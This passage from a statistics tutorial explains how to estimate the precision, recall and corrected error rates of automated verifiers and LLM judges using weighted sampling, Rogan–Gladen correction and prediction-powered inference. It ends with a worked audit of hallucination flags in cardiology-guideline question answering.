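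False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate. Two verifiers seldom raise the same false alarm, so false alarms lengthen the lists without adding much to the overlap. If B's list in the example contained 10 extra false alarms, the simple formula would give 90 errors instead of 75. The estimate also rises if the verifiers describe the same error in different words and nobody recognises the match.

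In *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They compared the results of a simple text search with a complete record of which parts of the proof used which others. Only 81.8% of the search's matches were real, and the capture–recapture estimate was 22% too high. Experts should therefore confirm the flags before anyone compares the lists.

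### Running the same verifier again

Running a verifier twice is easy, but two runs of the same model will probably miss mostly the same errors. Suppose there are 100 errors, and the verifier finds 60 in each of two runs, 57 of them the same. The overlap is large because the verifier is consistent, but capture–recapture would estimate from it a total of 63 errors and a recall of 95%, when the true recall is 60%.

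A small overlap between runs is more informative than a large one. If two runs each found 60 real errors but only 30 were the same, there must be at least 90 errors, so each run's recall is at most 67%.

When Litvak ran the language models three times on the psychology papers, the extra runs found no new errors. Repetition can raise recall in other settings, but Jayaram and colleagues point out that it also produces more false alarms. If each run reports ten possible problems and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error, someone has to check about 100 reports from ten runs to find one such error.

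### Mechanical checks with different blind spots

A second method is most useful when it works differently from the verifier. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) demonstrated this for *autoformalization*, in which an AI system translates ordinary mathematical statements into a formal language so that a computer can check their proofs. The computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement means the same as the original, so researchers usually ask a language model to judge that.

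Mei and Douglas added two mechanical checks. A *numerical check* tests whether a statement holds at sample points. A *vacuity check* looks for empty statements, for example those whose assumptions contradict each other and therefore imply anything. In one case, the source listed a function's zeros in order of absolute value, but the formal version ordered them by a different quantity, which made its assumptions impossible to satisfy. The language-model judges accepted the translation and the proof passed the computer's check, but the vacuity check found the error.

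The researchers also audited 351 statements from Beyond Compilation, a set of graduate-level mathematics problems. The numerical check flagged 76 statements, including 41 that the dataset had labelled correct. Experts found defects in all 41. The language-model checks flagged 50 statements labelled correct, and half of those flags were false alarms.

One of the defective statements claimed that a certain bound held with a single constant *C*. For the exponential function, the claim requires |*z*| ≤ *C*|*z*|² for every small *z*, so *C* must be at least 1/|*z*|. No constant is large enough, because 1/|*z*| grows without limit as *z* approaches zero. The formal version translated this false claim faithfully, and every language-model judge accepted it.

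Most of the 41 statements had a defect of this kind in the original mathematics, not in the translation. A judge checking only whether the translation was faithful could reasonably have accepted them. The dataset's "correct" labels also came from a language model, so the audit doesn't show that mathematicians had overlooked these defects.

The numerical check can't handle many statements about limits or infinite sums, and it can miss a statement that fails only at isolated points. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, it flagged 85 statements, but all of them were already labelled incorrect. Across all the checks, the audit found 61 defects among the Beyond Compilation statements labelled correct. The experts reviewed only flagged statements, so the number of remaining defects is unknown.

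The team with 1,000 failed runs can avoid this gap by combining a mechanical check with random sampling. Suppose a program searches the logs of the 800 unflagged runs and finds repeated server errors in 40. The experts read 20 of those 40 and a random 30 of the other 760. They find 14 environment failures among the 20 and one among the 30.

Each of the 14 failures represents 2 runs, and the single failure among the 30 represents about 25. The estimated number of missed failures is about 53, so recall is 69% (120 of 173). This estimate remains valid even if the program and the verifier miss the same failures, because the experts also read a random sample of the runs that neither had flagged. But nearly half of the 53 comes from one run, so the team should spend any extra reading time on the group of 760.

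## Calculating accuracy and the corrected error rate

The experts read the sample and found environment failures in 30 of the 50 flagged runs and 4 of the 50 unflagged runs. The team can fill in its two-by-two table with these counts.

### Weighting the counts

The weights are 4 for flagged runs and 16 for unflagged runs:

| | Truly an environment failure | Not an environment failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
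| **Labelled "environment failure"** | 30 × 4 = 120 | 20 × 4 = 80 | 200 |
| **Labelled "agent error"** | 4 × 16 = 64 | 46 × 16 = 736 | 800 |
| **Total** | 184 | 816 | 1,000 |

The estimated share of environment failures is 18.4%, close to the 20% the team was about to report. But the verifier mislabelled about 144 runs. The two percentages are close because its 80 false flags and 64 missed failures nearly cancel out.

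Leaving out the weights would badly distort most of the other results:

| Measure | Without weights | With weights | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 30/50 = 60% | 120/200 = 60% | 46% to 72% |
| Recall | 30/34 = 88% | 120/184 = 65% | 42% to 83% |
| Specificity | 46/66 = 70% | 736/816 = 90% | 87% to 93% |
| Share of environment failures | 34/100 = 34% | 184/1,000 = 18.4% | 12% to 25% |

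As in the cancer-scan example, the weights change recall and specificity but not precision.

This method is called *inverse-probability weighting*, and statisticians often call the result a Horvitz–Thompson estimate. A run with a one in sixteen chance of selection adds 16 to the total if the team draws it and nothing otherwise. Its average contribution over many possible samples is 1, so the estimated total is right on average. This holds no matter how inaccurate the verifier is, because the team uses its labels only to sort the runs into groups.

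In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) make the same point about a model's stated confidence in its answers. They grouped answers by confidence, sampled from each group and weighted the results by group size. The estimates were accurate even though most of the models they tested were overconfident.

#### Correcting only the labels that experts read

Correcting only the labels that the experts overturned and then recounting leaves all the mistakes among the 900 unread runs in place. In the running example, the recount happens to match the weighted estimate, because 200 − 20 + 4 is also 184. If the experts had found 6 missed failures instead of 4, the recount would give 186, while the weighted estimate would be 216.

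Published counts sometimes contain such mistakes. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, used a language model to look for inconsistent materials in 1,507 tasks in which AI agents must reproduce security flaws. Their total of 338 inconsistent tasks includes corrections to two labels that a blind review of a sample had overturned, but it doesn't account for errors in the labels outside that sample.

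*An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) used an AI agent to label 1,220 records. Two of the researchers audited a random sample of 293, removing 30 labels and adding 136. The agent's precision was 95.9% (Wilson interval 94.2% to 97.1%) and its recall was 83.9%. The final dataset uses the corrected labels for the audited records and the agent's original labels for the rest.

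These two figures are enough to estimate the true number of labels:

true number = reported number × precision / recall

For the agent's labels, the ratio is 0.959/0.839, so the true number is about 14% higher than the reported one. The study calls the unaudited shares slight overestimates because the auditors removed about 4% of the labels. This may be true of each record's main label, since the missing labels were mostly secondary ones, but it can't be true of all the labels together.

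### How uncertain the total is

On their own, the 100 runs establish only that at least 34 of the 1,000 runs were environment failures and at least 66 were not, so the true number of environment failures could be anywhere from 34 to 934. Choi and colleagues call such limits *identification bounds*. The much narrower interval in the table depends on the random selection of runs within each group.

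To calculate it, the team adds up the uncertainty from the two groups:

1. The variance of a sample share is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For the flagged runs it is 0.60 × 0.40/50 = 0.0048, and for the unflagged runs it is 0.08 × 0.92/50 = 0.00147.
2. The flagged runs make up 0.2 of the total and the unflagged runs 0.8. Each variance is multiplied by the square of its group's share, giving 0.000192 and 0.000942.
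3. The sum is 0.001134. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.0337.
4. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of 6.6 percentage points.

The team has read a noticeable part of each group, which reduces the uncertainty. The *finite-population correction* accounts for this by multiplying the first variance by 1 − 50/200 and the second by 1 − 50/800. The margin shrinks to 6.3 points, which gives an interval of about 121 to 247 environment failures. The original figure of 200 is well inside this interval, so the audit does not show that the reported 20% was wrong.

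More than four fifths of the variance comes from the unflagged runs, where the estimate is based on four failures. Reading another 100 unflagged runs would reduce the margin to about 3.9 points if the rates stayed the same, while reading another 100 flagged runs would reduce it only to 5.9.

Recall is even less certain. The Wilson interval for 4 out of 50 is 3.2% to 18.8%, or about 25 to 151 missed failures. Also allowing for the uncertainty in the 120 correct flags gives the recall interval in the table, 42% to 83%. The verifier might therefore miss most environment failures or fewer than a fifth of them. These intervals all assume that the experts' judgements are correct and that the runs are independent.

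### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The team will probably use the same verifier again, on runs that nobody has read. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests that also works here. If *θ* is the true share of environment failures, the verifier's flags come from two sources:

flag rate = recall × *θ* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *θ*)

The first term is the real failures that it catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for *θ* gives

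*θ* = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

For the 1,000 runs, this is (0.200 + 0.902 − 1)/(0.652 + 0.902 − 1) = 0.102/0.554, or 18.4%.

The corrected rate matches the weighted estimate because the recall and specificity came from the same weighted table, so the match confirms the arithmetic but adds no new evidence. The unweighted recall and specificity would give an impossible error rate of −18%. At the unweighted specificity of 70%, the verifier would wrongly flag about 30% of sound runs, so it would be very unlikely to flag only 20% of all runs.

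#### Applying it to new runs

Suppose the verifier flags 300 of the next 1,000 failed runs. The Rogan–Gladen formula then gives a true share of 36%. If the team instead assumes that 60% of the new flags are real and that the verifier missed failures in 8% of the unflagged runs, as before, the total is 180 + 56 = 236 failures, or about 24%.

The two results differ because the Rogan–Gladen formula assumes constant recall and specificity, while the other calculation assumes constant precision and a constant share of unflagged runs with a missed failure. But precision rises when the error becomes more common.

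For this reason, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, prefer Rogan–Gladen when the true rate may have changed since the human review. In a simulation, they held the true rate in the new data at 50% and varied it between 25% and 75% in the human-labelled data. Only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased among the five methods they compared. The simulated judge's error rates depended only on whether an answer was correct, as the formula requires. A real verifier's error rates may also differ on long records, unfamiliar websites or another agent's runs.

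#### Small denominators

The denominator, recall + specificity − 1, is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that flags sound and faulty runs equally often. The formula divides by J, so a small J magnifies every error in the numerator.

In the running example, J is 0.554, and a one-percentage-point change in the flag rate moves the corrected share by 1.8 points. For the tool-failure scanner that Mohl and colleagues ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, J was only 0.09, so the same change would move it by 11 points.

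The correction removes the bias on average but adds random error. With a weak verifier or a small audit, the added error can easily be larger than the bias, so the corrected figure can be further from the truth than the raw one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) notes that researchers in veterinary epidemiology had shown this by 2003.

#### Why more automated labels don't help much

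Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected share. With *f* for the flag rate, it is

[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/*m*₀ + *θ*² × recall × (1 − recall)/*m*₁] / J²

Here *n* is the number of new runs with automated labels, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of human-reviewed runs with and without the error. Only the first term shrinks as the verifier labels more runs.

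Suppose the team had estimated recall from 50 true environment failures and specificity from 50 other runs, and got the same 65% and 90%. If the verifier then flagged 20% of 1,000 new runs, the margin of error would be 13.7 points. With 100,000 new runs, it would still be 12.9 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 runs that people read.

The team might do better to ignore the verifier and have experts read a random sample of the new runs. Choi and colleagues compare the number of human labels that the two approaches need for equal precision. Under their formula, correcting this verifier's labels would take about 2.4 times as many human labels as reading runs at random, even with unlimited verifier labels. The formula also assumes the best mix of reviewed runs, here about 27 with an environment failure and 73 without. Experts would normally have to read about 150 runs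 to find 27 with an environment failure.

Better verifiers often fail this test too. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The correction reduced the number of human labels needed for only 6 of the 56 pairs of judge and judged model, and for none on a similar benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but using its judgements would have required four times as many human labels as direct review. High accuracy was easy to reach because most of GPT-5.5's answers were right.

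Lee and colleagues derive that when a judge's recall and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the correction to beat human review alone. Just above that threshold, the correction helps only if the true rate is close to 50%. At 90%, it helps when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbot answers met their condition for the correction to help, but a judge on an easier benchmark did.

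### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is another way to combine many automated labels with a few human ones. It measures the verifier's average error without estimating recall or specificity.

Suppose the team had drawn its 100 runs completely at random and, by chance, 25 of them were flagged. The experts found environment failures in 15 of those 25 and in 6 of the other 75.

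1. Average the automated labels over all 1,000 runs. The verifier flagged 20%.
2. Find the mean difference between the human and automated labels in the sample. The experts found environment failures in 21% of the sampled runs and the verifier flagged 25%, so the difference is −4 points.
3. Add the difference to the first average. The estimate is 20% − 4, or 16%.

The estimate is right on average over many random samples, even if the verifier is heavily biased, because the same bias appears in steps 1 and 2. But the basic method overcorrects for this sample. The share of flagged runs is 5 points higher in the sample than in the full set, and step 3 in effect subtracts all 5 points from the experts' 21%. An extra flagged run adds less than one environment failure on average, because some flags are false and some unflagged runs contain failures.

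The *tuned* version, often called PPI++, multiplies this adjustment by a factor λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (automated average over all runs − automated average in the sample)

In the sample, 60% of flagged runs and 8% of unflagged runs were environment failures. Replacing an unflagged run with a flagged one therefore adds 0.52 failures on average, so λ should be about 0.52. The estimate becomes 21% + 0.52 × (20% − 25%), or 18.4%.

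The team would get the same result by weighting the two groups to their real sizes (0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 8%). In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that in general, for yes-or-no labels and large samples, the tuned method is equivalent to estimating the error rate separately for each automated label, and no other standard method has a smaller variance. The team's weighted estimate therefore uses all the information in the verifier's yes-or-no labels.

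With 100 randomly chosen runs, human labels alone would give a margin of about 7.2 points. The basic method would reduce it to 7.0 and the tuned one to 6.1. If the verifier had been slightly worse, the basic method would have been less precise than using human labels alone.

Prediction-powered inference also needs weights if the sample is stratified. In the team's real audit, the mean difference was −40 points among the flagged runs and +8 among the unflagged ones. Weighted by group size, these average −1.6 points, which again gives an estimate of 18.4%. A plain average over the 100 runs would be −16 points, which would give only 4%.

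### When automated labels save human work

The gain depends on the correlation *r* between the human and automated labels. If automated labels are plentiful, the tuned method multiplies the width of the interval by about √(1 − *r*²), so 100 human labels give about as much precision as 100/(1 − *r*²) would without the automated labels.

| Squared correlation, *r*² | Largest reduction in interval width | 100 human labels are worth about |
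|---|---|---|
| 0.085 | 4% | 109 |
| 0.20 | 11% | 125 |
| 0.29 (the running example) | 16% | 140 |
| 0.40 | 23% | 167 |

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* suggests that *r*² should be at least 0.4 for the method to be worthwhile, and that a judge with an *r*² below 0.2 is too poor to use. Its software does not give results with fewer than 15 human labels. By these rules of thumb, the team's verifier is borderline.

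A public example with agent records falls in the same range. R-Judge is a set of 568 conversations between users and AI agents that experts have labelled safe or unsafe. GLIDE's *Case Study*, an example in a statistics package's documentation, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge all of them. The experts labelled 52.5% of the conversations unsafe, and Claude labelled 65.5% unsafe. The correlation between the two sets of labels was 0.59, so *r*² is about 0.35.

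The case study then repeatedly hid all but about 100 of the expert labels and tried to recover the true rate of 52.5%. Intervals from Claude's labels alone were narrow but contained the true rate far less often than they should have. Prediction-powered inference gave valid intervals. The best version also stratified the sample by the agent's field of use, such as finance or programming, and with 100 human labels it was about as precise as using 157 human labels alone. That is a useful saving if each label takes an expert 15 minutes, though part of it came from the stratification.

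The first row of the table comes from a case where the method barely helped. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 judge configurations with workers' ratings of AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. The workers found 61.1% of the answers acceptable, while the judges' figures ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. The workers' ratings were enough to correct the judges' averages. But the judges' scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings, so they could make the corrected estimates only about 4% more precise. Each answer had only one worker's rating, so some of the unexplained variation may be disagreement among workers.

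Lyu and Thompson cite a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of human labels needed. This limit matters most for the newest models, because there may be no judge more accurate than they are.

Researchers don't always check whether the automated labels helped at all. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on people's choices between answers from Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They used 10% of the choices as human labels and hid the rest. The average widths of their 90% intervals were:

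| Method | Width, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 27 to 30 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 35 to 44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 |

The tuned method is clearly the best of the three. But each comparison had only 41 to 49 human labels, and the standard formula for a proportion gives an interval at most 26 percentage points wide from those labels alone. The judges were weak, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46, and apparently added little or nothing to the human labels. Anyone who uses these methods should also calculate the interval from the human labels alone.

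### When systems share one set of human labels

Teams often use a verifier to compare two agents. The cheapest approach is to have experts review runs from one agent, then use the verifier's recall and specificity on those runs to correct both agents' error rates. This works only if the verifier has the same recall and specificity on the other agent's runs.

Suppose the environment caused 18.4% of the failures for both agent A and agent B. The verifier's recall is 65% on both, but its specificity falls from 90% on agent A to 80% on agent B, perhaps because agent B often outputs claims that its tools are at fault. The verifier would flag about 28% of agent B's failed runs. Correcting that figure with the verifier's error rates on agent A gives 33%, which is further from the true 18.4% than the uncorrected 28%.

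Fiedler found a more extreme case in real data. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the biology questions in MMLU-Pro. A judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The benchmark has an answer key, so Fiedler could compare the estimates with the true difference in accuracy, which was 4.8 percentage points in Gemma's favor.

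| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | |
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, human labels for Qwen only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, human labels for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, human labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The correction used human labels for Qwen alone, so it did not account for the correct Gemma answers that the judge had rejected. When two models share one correction, their corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. Here the raw difference had the wrong sign, and dividing it by a J of 0.38 made it more than twice as large. The problem was not apparent from the interval.

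Using separate labels for each model removed the false certainty, but the Rogan–Gladen interval became too wide to be useful. The tuned method picked the right winner, but its interval also excluded the true difference. Because the judge is so weak, the tuned method relies mostly on the human-labelled questions, and Gemma may have done unusually well on those.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, the difference between the two values, and a confidence interval for that difference. A large difference, as in biology, is a clear warning against using a shared correction. The correction can still be wrong when the difference is small. On the maths questions, the interval included zero, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were almost level.

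Lee and colleagues defend reusing one set of labels when the judge's mistakes depend only on whether the answer is correct. Fiedler accepts the mathematics but is more cautious about relying on that condition in practice. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* supports this caution. It found that judges tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider, and it recommends measuring a judge's errors separately for each model the judge evaluates.

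*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* gives an example in which a judge had "substantial agreement" with people but still produced a highly significant difference that did not exist. Collecting more automated labels makes this worse, because the interval gets narrower around the wrong value. For the team with 1,000 failed runs, the recall of 65% and specificity of 90% describe the verifier only on this agent's failures, so comparing this agent with a second one requires expert review of the second agent's runs too.

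### More than two kinds of error

The same methods work when a verifier chooses among several labels. The two-by-two table becomes a *confusion matrix*, which shows how often the verifier gives each label to each true kind of case. Suppose an audit of a three-label verifier found these rates:

| Verifier's label | True environment failures | True task defects | True agent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
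| Environment failure | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Task defect | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Agent error | 20% | 30% | 85% |

In a new set of runs, the verifier labels 18% as environment failures, 14.5% as task defects and 67.5% as agent errors. Each of these shares is a weighted sum of the true shares. For example, the 18% equals 0.70 times the true share of environment failures, plus 0.20 times that of task defects, plus 0.10 times that of agent errors. Solving the three equations, one from each row, gives true shares of 10% environment failures, 20% task defects and 70% agent errors. The verifier labeled more runs as environment failures than as task defects, although task defects were twice as common.

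Multiplying the reported shares by the inverse of the matrix solves these equations. With two classes, this gives the Rogan–Gladen formula. If the verifier assigns labels in nearly the same proportions to two classes, their columns are nearly identical and the solution becomes unstable, as it does when J is small.

Correcting for more classes also takes many more human labels. A matrix for three classes has 6 independent rates to estimate, and one for nine classes has 72. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that sorted 1,000 papers into six grades, with 200 human labels for the correction. There were 250 "weak accept" papers. The judge counted 312 on average, and the correction brought that down to 265. For "weak reject", the correction hardly helped, turning an overestimate of 22 papers into an underestimate of 20. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare categories before applying the correction.

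To estimate the shares in the same runs that it audited, a team can sample runs from each of the verifier's labels, count the true classes in each sample and multiply by the weights, as in the two-label example. This method requires no inversion. If the experts find a class only once or twice, its total will still be very uncertain.

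## A complete audit worked through: medical claims

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* tests a system that answers questions about heart disease, checks its answers with a verifier and rewrites any claim that fails the check. The researchers, two computer scientists and a hospital doctor, classified every claim the verifier flagged on the first pass and had a second model repeat part of the checking. Only about half of the flagged claims were real errors, even though the correct answers are printed in the guidelines. The doctor also looked for errors among claims the verifier had accepted.

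### From 160 questions to 606 flags

The 160 questions cover four guidelines that the European Society of Cardiology (ESC) issued between 2021 and 2025. One hundred describe a patient from a published case report, and the other 60 ask for facts such as thresholds.

GPT-5.4 answered each question in six or seven sentences without seeing the guidelines. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into single claims and acted as the verifier. For each general medical claim, a search program retrieved the five most similar guideline passages, and the verifier marked the claim "supported", "refuted" or "unverifiable". A "refuted" verdict counts as a flag. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the refuted claims, in up to three rounds.

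The researchers compared four ways of searching the guidelines:

- **Coarse:** 525 passages, with most tables kept whole.
- **Atomic:** 1,035 shorter passages, with each recommendation in a table standing alone.
- **Atomic, filtered by guideline:** only passages from the guideline that the question came from.
- **Atomic, filtered by section:** only passages from the relevant sections of that guideline.

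They ran everything three times, which gave 160 × 4 × 3 = 1,920 checked answers and 606 first-pass flags. Within a run, all four set-ups checked the same answer, so the verifier could flag one claim up to four times per run and twelve times in all. The researchers grouped flags that concerned the same claim, using a program that never put two claims with different numbers together, and made seven corrections by hand. This left 160 distinct cases. (That this equals the number of questions is a coincidence.)

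### Four classes of flag

| Class | Meaning | Flags | Distinct cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| True hallucination | The claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 59 |
| Verifier error | The claim agrees with the guideline | 235 | 75 |
| Cross-source | Another source supports the claim, and the guideline doesn't directly contradict it | 50 | 18 |
| Version mismatch | The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 8 |
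| **Total** | | **606** | **160** |

Most of the true hallucinations were close to correct. Of the 59 distinct cases, 25 had a wrong number and 14 changed the strength or logic of a recommendation. Such errors can differ from the source by only a few words. For example, the ESC (2024) guideline on atrial fibrillation uses "is recommended" for Class I treatments and "should be considered" for Class IIa, where the evidence is less settled. Only 6 cases attributed a claim to a part of the guideline that doesn't contain it.

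The verifier therefore had to detect small differences using only five short passages. It could easily misclassify a passage as a contradiction when the passage applied to another group of patients or stated a threshold in different units.

### Precision between 37% and 61%

| Set-up | Flags | True hallucinations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 141 | 63 | 44.7% |
| Atomic | 154 | 72 | 46.8% |
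| Atomic, filtered by guideline | 157 | 71 | 45.2% |
| Atomic, filtered by section | 154 | 78 | 50.6% |

Shorter passages exposed more real errors than coarse ones (72 against 63) but also produced more unwanted flags (82 against 78), so precision hardly changed. The section filter had the highest precision, 51% against 45% for coarse passages, but that gap is small enough to be due to chance. The filter also relied on information about which sections each question came from, which may not be available when a system answers a doctor's question.

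The definition of a correct flag matters more than the choice of search:

| What counts as a correct flag | Share of flags | Share of distinct cases |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucinations only | 284/606 = 47% | 59/160 = 37% |
| Also version mismatches | 321/606 = 53% | 67/160 = 42% |
| Also cross-source claims | 371/606 = 61% | 85/160 = 53% |

The middle row is probably the fairest. The verifier's instructions were to answer "refuted" only if a passage clearly contradicted the claim, and "unverifiable" if the passages didn't settle the matter. The guidelines don't directly contradict a cross-source claim, so flagging it was a mistake. A version mismatch does contradict the text the verifier was given, and a doctor who wants current advice would want to know about it. The researchers also count three version mismatches among the genuine errors left in the final answers.

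Precision is lower for distinct cases because the verifier flagged each true hallucination 4.8 times on average and each false positive only 3.1 times. Repeated flags are therefore some evidence of a true hallucination. Of the cases flagged under all four set-ups, 56% were true hallucinations, compared with 26% of those flagged under only one.

### The second verifier

The researchers gave 906 of the verifier's decisions to GPT-5.4, with the same instructions and passages. The 906 consisted of all 606 flags and a sample of 300 claims marked "supported".

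| | Second verifier: refuted | Second verifier: not refuted |
|---|---|---|
| **First verifier: refuted** | 383 | 223 |
| **First verifier: supported** | 11 | 289 |

The two models agreed on 672 of the 906 decisions, or 74.2%. Chance alone would give 47.8%, so Cohen's kappa is 0.505. Flags make up two thirds of this sample but only about 4% of the system's decisions. Weighting the accepted claims to their real number, 14,274, raises raw agreement to about 95%, mainly because both models accept nearly everything. Kappa changes little, to about 0.48.

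A system could act only on flags that both models support. That would keep 383 flags, of which 234 are true hallucinations, so precision would rise from 47% to 61%. It would also discard 50 of the 284 true hallucinations.

But the second verifier also refuted 113 of the 235 claims that the audit had classed as verifier errors. The two models may have made the same mistakes, since they read the same passages, or some of the audit's labels may be wrong. GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, so it could share any misconceptions in them.

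### Recall in one run and in three

The researchers measured recall as the share of the 59 distinct true hallucinations that the verifier flagged.

| Set-up | Average for one run | Flagged in at least one of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 35.6% | 42/59 = 71% |
| Atomic | 37.9% | 42/59 = 71% |
| Atomic, filtered by guideline | 37.9% | 43/59 = 73% |
| Atomic, filtered by section | 41.2% | 47/59 = 80% |

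Only about 12% of the true hallucinations found under each set-up were flagged in all three runs. The researchers recommend running the system three times where recall matters, because it costs only a few cents more per question.

Each run apparently began with a newly written answer, so an error flagged only in the first run may not have been in the other two answers. If so, the verifier didn't miss it, and the 36% to 41% understates how well it finds errors in a given answer. Repeating the whole process would also find errors in answers that the user never receives. Running the verifier several times on one fixed answer would show whether repetition helps.

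The choice of denominator has the opposite effect. The 59 cases include only errors that the verifier flagged in at least one run of any set-up, so the combined recall of all set-ups and runs is 100% by definition, as in any audit limited to flagged cases.

### A blind probe of accepted claims

Of the 300 sampled claims marked "supported", the second verifier had agreed with 289 and disputed 11. The doctor reviewed 100 of the 300, including all 11 disputed claims and a random 89 of the others, without seeing either model's verdict.

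| Group | Claims in the sample of 300 | Claims read | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second verifier agreed | 289 | 89 | 2 | 2.2% |
| Second verifier disputed | 11 | 11 | 3 | 27.3% |

The raw error rate is 5/100, or 5%, but the disputed claims make up 11% of the claims read and less than 4% of the 300. Weighting each group by its real share gives

(289/300) × (2/89) + (11/300) × (3/11) = 2.16% + 1.00% = 3.2%

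The raw figure is too high by a factor of about 1.6, not "roughly threefold" as the researchers state. An error rate of 3.2% across all 14,274 accepted claims gives about 452 wrong claims. The number of distinct mistakes is smaller, because the four set-ups checked the same answers.

#### The interval of 0.7% to 6.7%

The researchers used a bootstrap, redrawing the claims in each group at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the rate 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results ran from 0.7% to 6.7%, or 95 to 963 wrong claims.

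The interval is wide because two claims account for two thirds of the estimate. About one redraw in eight contains neither claim, so its rate depends entirely on the disputed group. For example, such a redraw with two errors among its 11 disputed claims gives a rate of 0.7%. One more error among the other 89 claims would have raised the estimate by 1.1 points.

Combining the Wilson intervals for the two groups gives a range of about 1.5% to 8.6%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* found Wilson intervals more reliable in small samples.

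#### What the five errors were

All five errors were small deviations. One answer labeled a Class IIa recommendation as Class I, another excluded 130 mmHg from a blood-pressure target that includes it, and a third made the conditions for exercise too broad. The other two answers both put the threshold for an atrial high-rate episode, a burst of fast heart rhythm recorded by an implanted device, at 175 beats per minute instead of 170.

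Whether this last one is an error depends on the source. According to *Predictors for Device-Detected Subclinical Atrial Fibrillation*, studies and manufacturers use thresholds from 170 to 200, including 175. If the verifier had flagged these two claims, the audit might have classed them as cross-source. Without them, the estimated rate would be between 1.0% and 2.5%, depending on which group they came from. The doctor judged accepted claims only as correct or incorrect, so the probe's definition of an error differs slightly from the audit's definition of a true hallucination.

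#### Errors the probe could miss

The system also lets "unverifiable" claims through, and the probe did not include any. The results in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) are a reason to sample them too. In that study, GPT-5.4 verified medical answers that clinicians had checked. "Refuted" verdicts alone found 26% of the errors, with 56% precision. Counting "no evidence" verdicts as flags too raised recall to 42% and lowered precision to 47%, so a fair number of errors were in claims for which the verifier had found no evidence.

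The doctor may also have missed some errors. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), individual readers of medical chatbot answers found only about 21% of the errors in a reference set built with medical experts' rulings. Those readers included students and AI researchers, and had to find errors within longer passages. A doctor reading single claims should do better, but anyone working from memory can easily confuse 170 with 175. If the doctor caught half of the wrong claims, the true rate would be about 6.3%.

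#### Recall over all errors

The probe lets us estimate recall without limiting it to errors that the verifier flagged somewhere. The verifier flagged 284 true hallucinations and accepted an estimated 452 wrong claims, so its estimated recall was 284/736, or 39%. The bootstrap interval for the accepted claims gives a recall between 23% and 75%. The 39% is close to the published figures for one run, but largely by coincidence, since the two calculations use different denominators.

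The second verifier could help find some of the missed errors. It disputed 3.7% of the accepted claims it checked, and those contained about a third of the estimated errors. If the same held for all 14,274 accepted claims, a reviewer could find roughly 140 of the 452 missed errors by reading about 520 claims. However, the error rate in the disputed group is estimated from only 11 claims, and its 95% interval is 10% to 57%.

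### When the system acts on a bad flag

A false flag is more than a nuisance here, because the system rewrites whatever the verifier refutes. GPT-5.4 may then replace a correct claim with a wrong one. The outcomes for the two largest classes were:

| Outcome | True hallucinations (59 cases) | Verifier errors (75 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Final claim correct | 38 | 18 |
| Claim weakened | 8 | 17 |
| Rewriting made the claim wrong, or wrong in a new way | 4 | 15 |
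| Claim kept despite the flag | 1 | 12 |
| Still refuted after the last round | 6 | 8 |
| Mixed outcomes across runs or set-ups | 2 | 5 |

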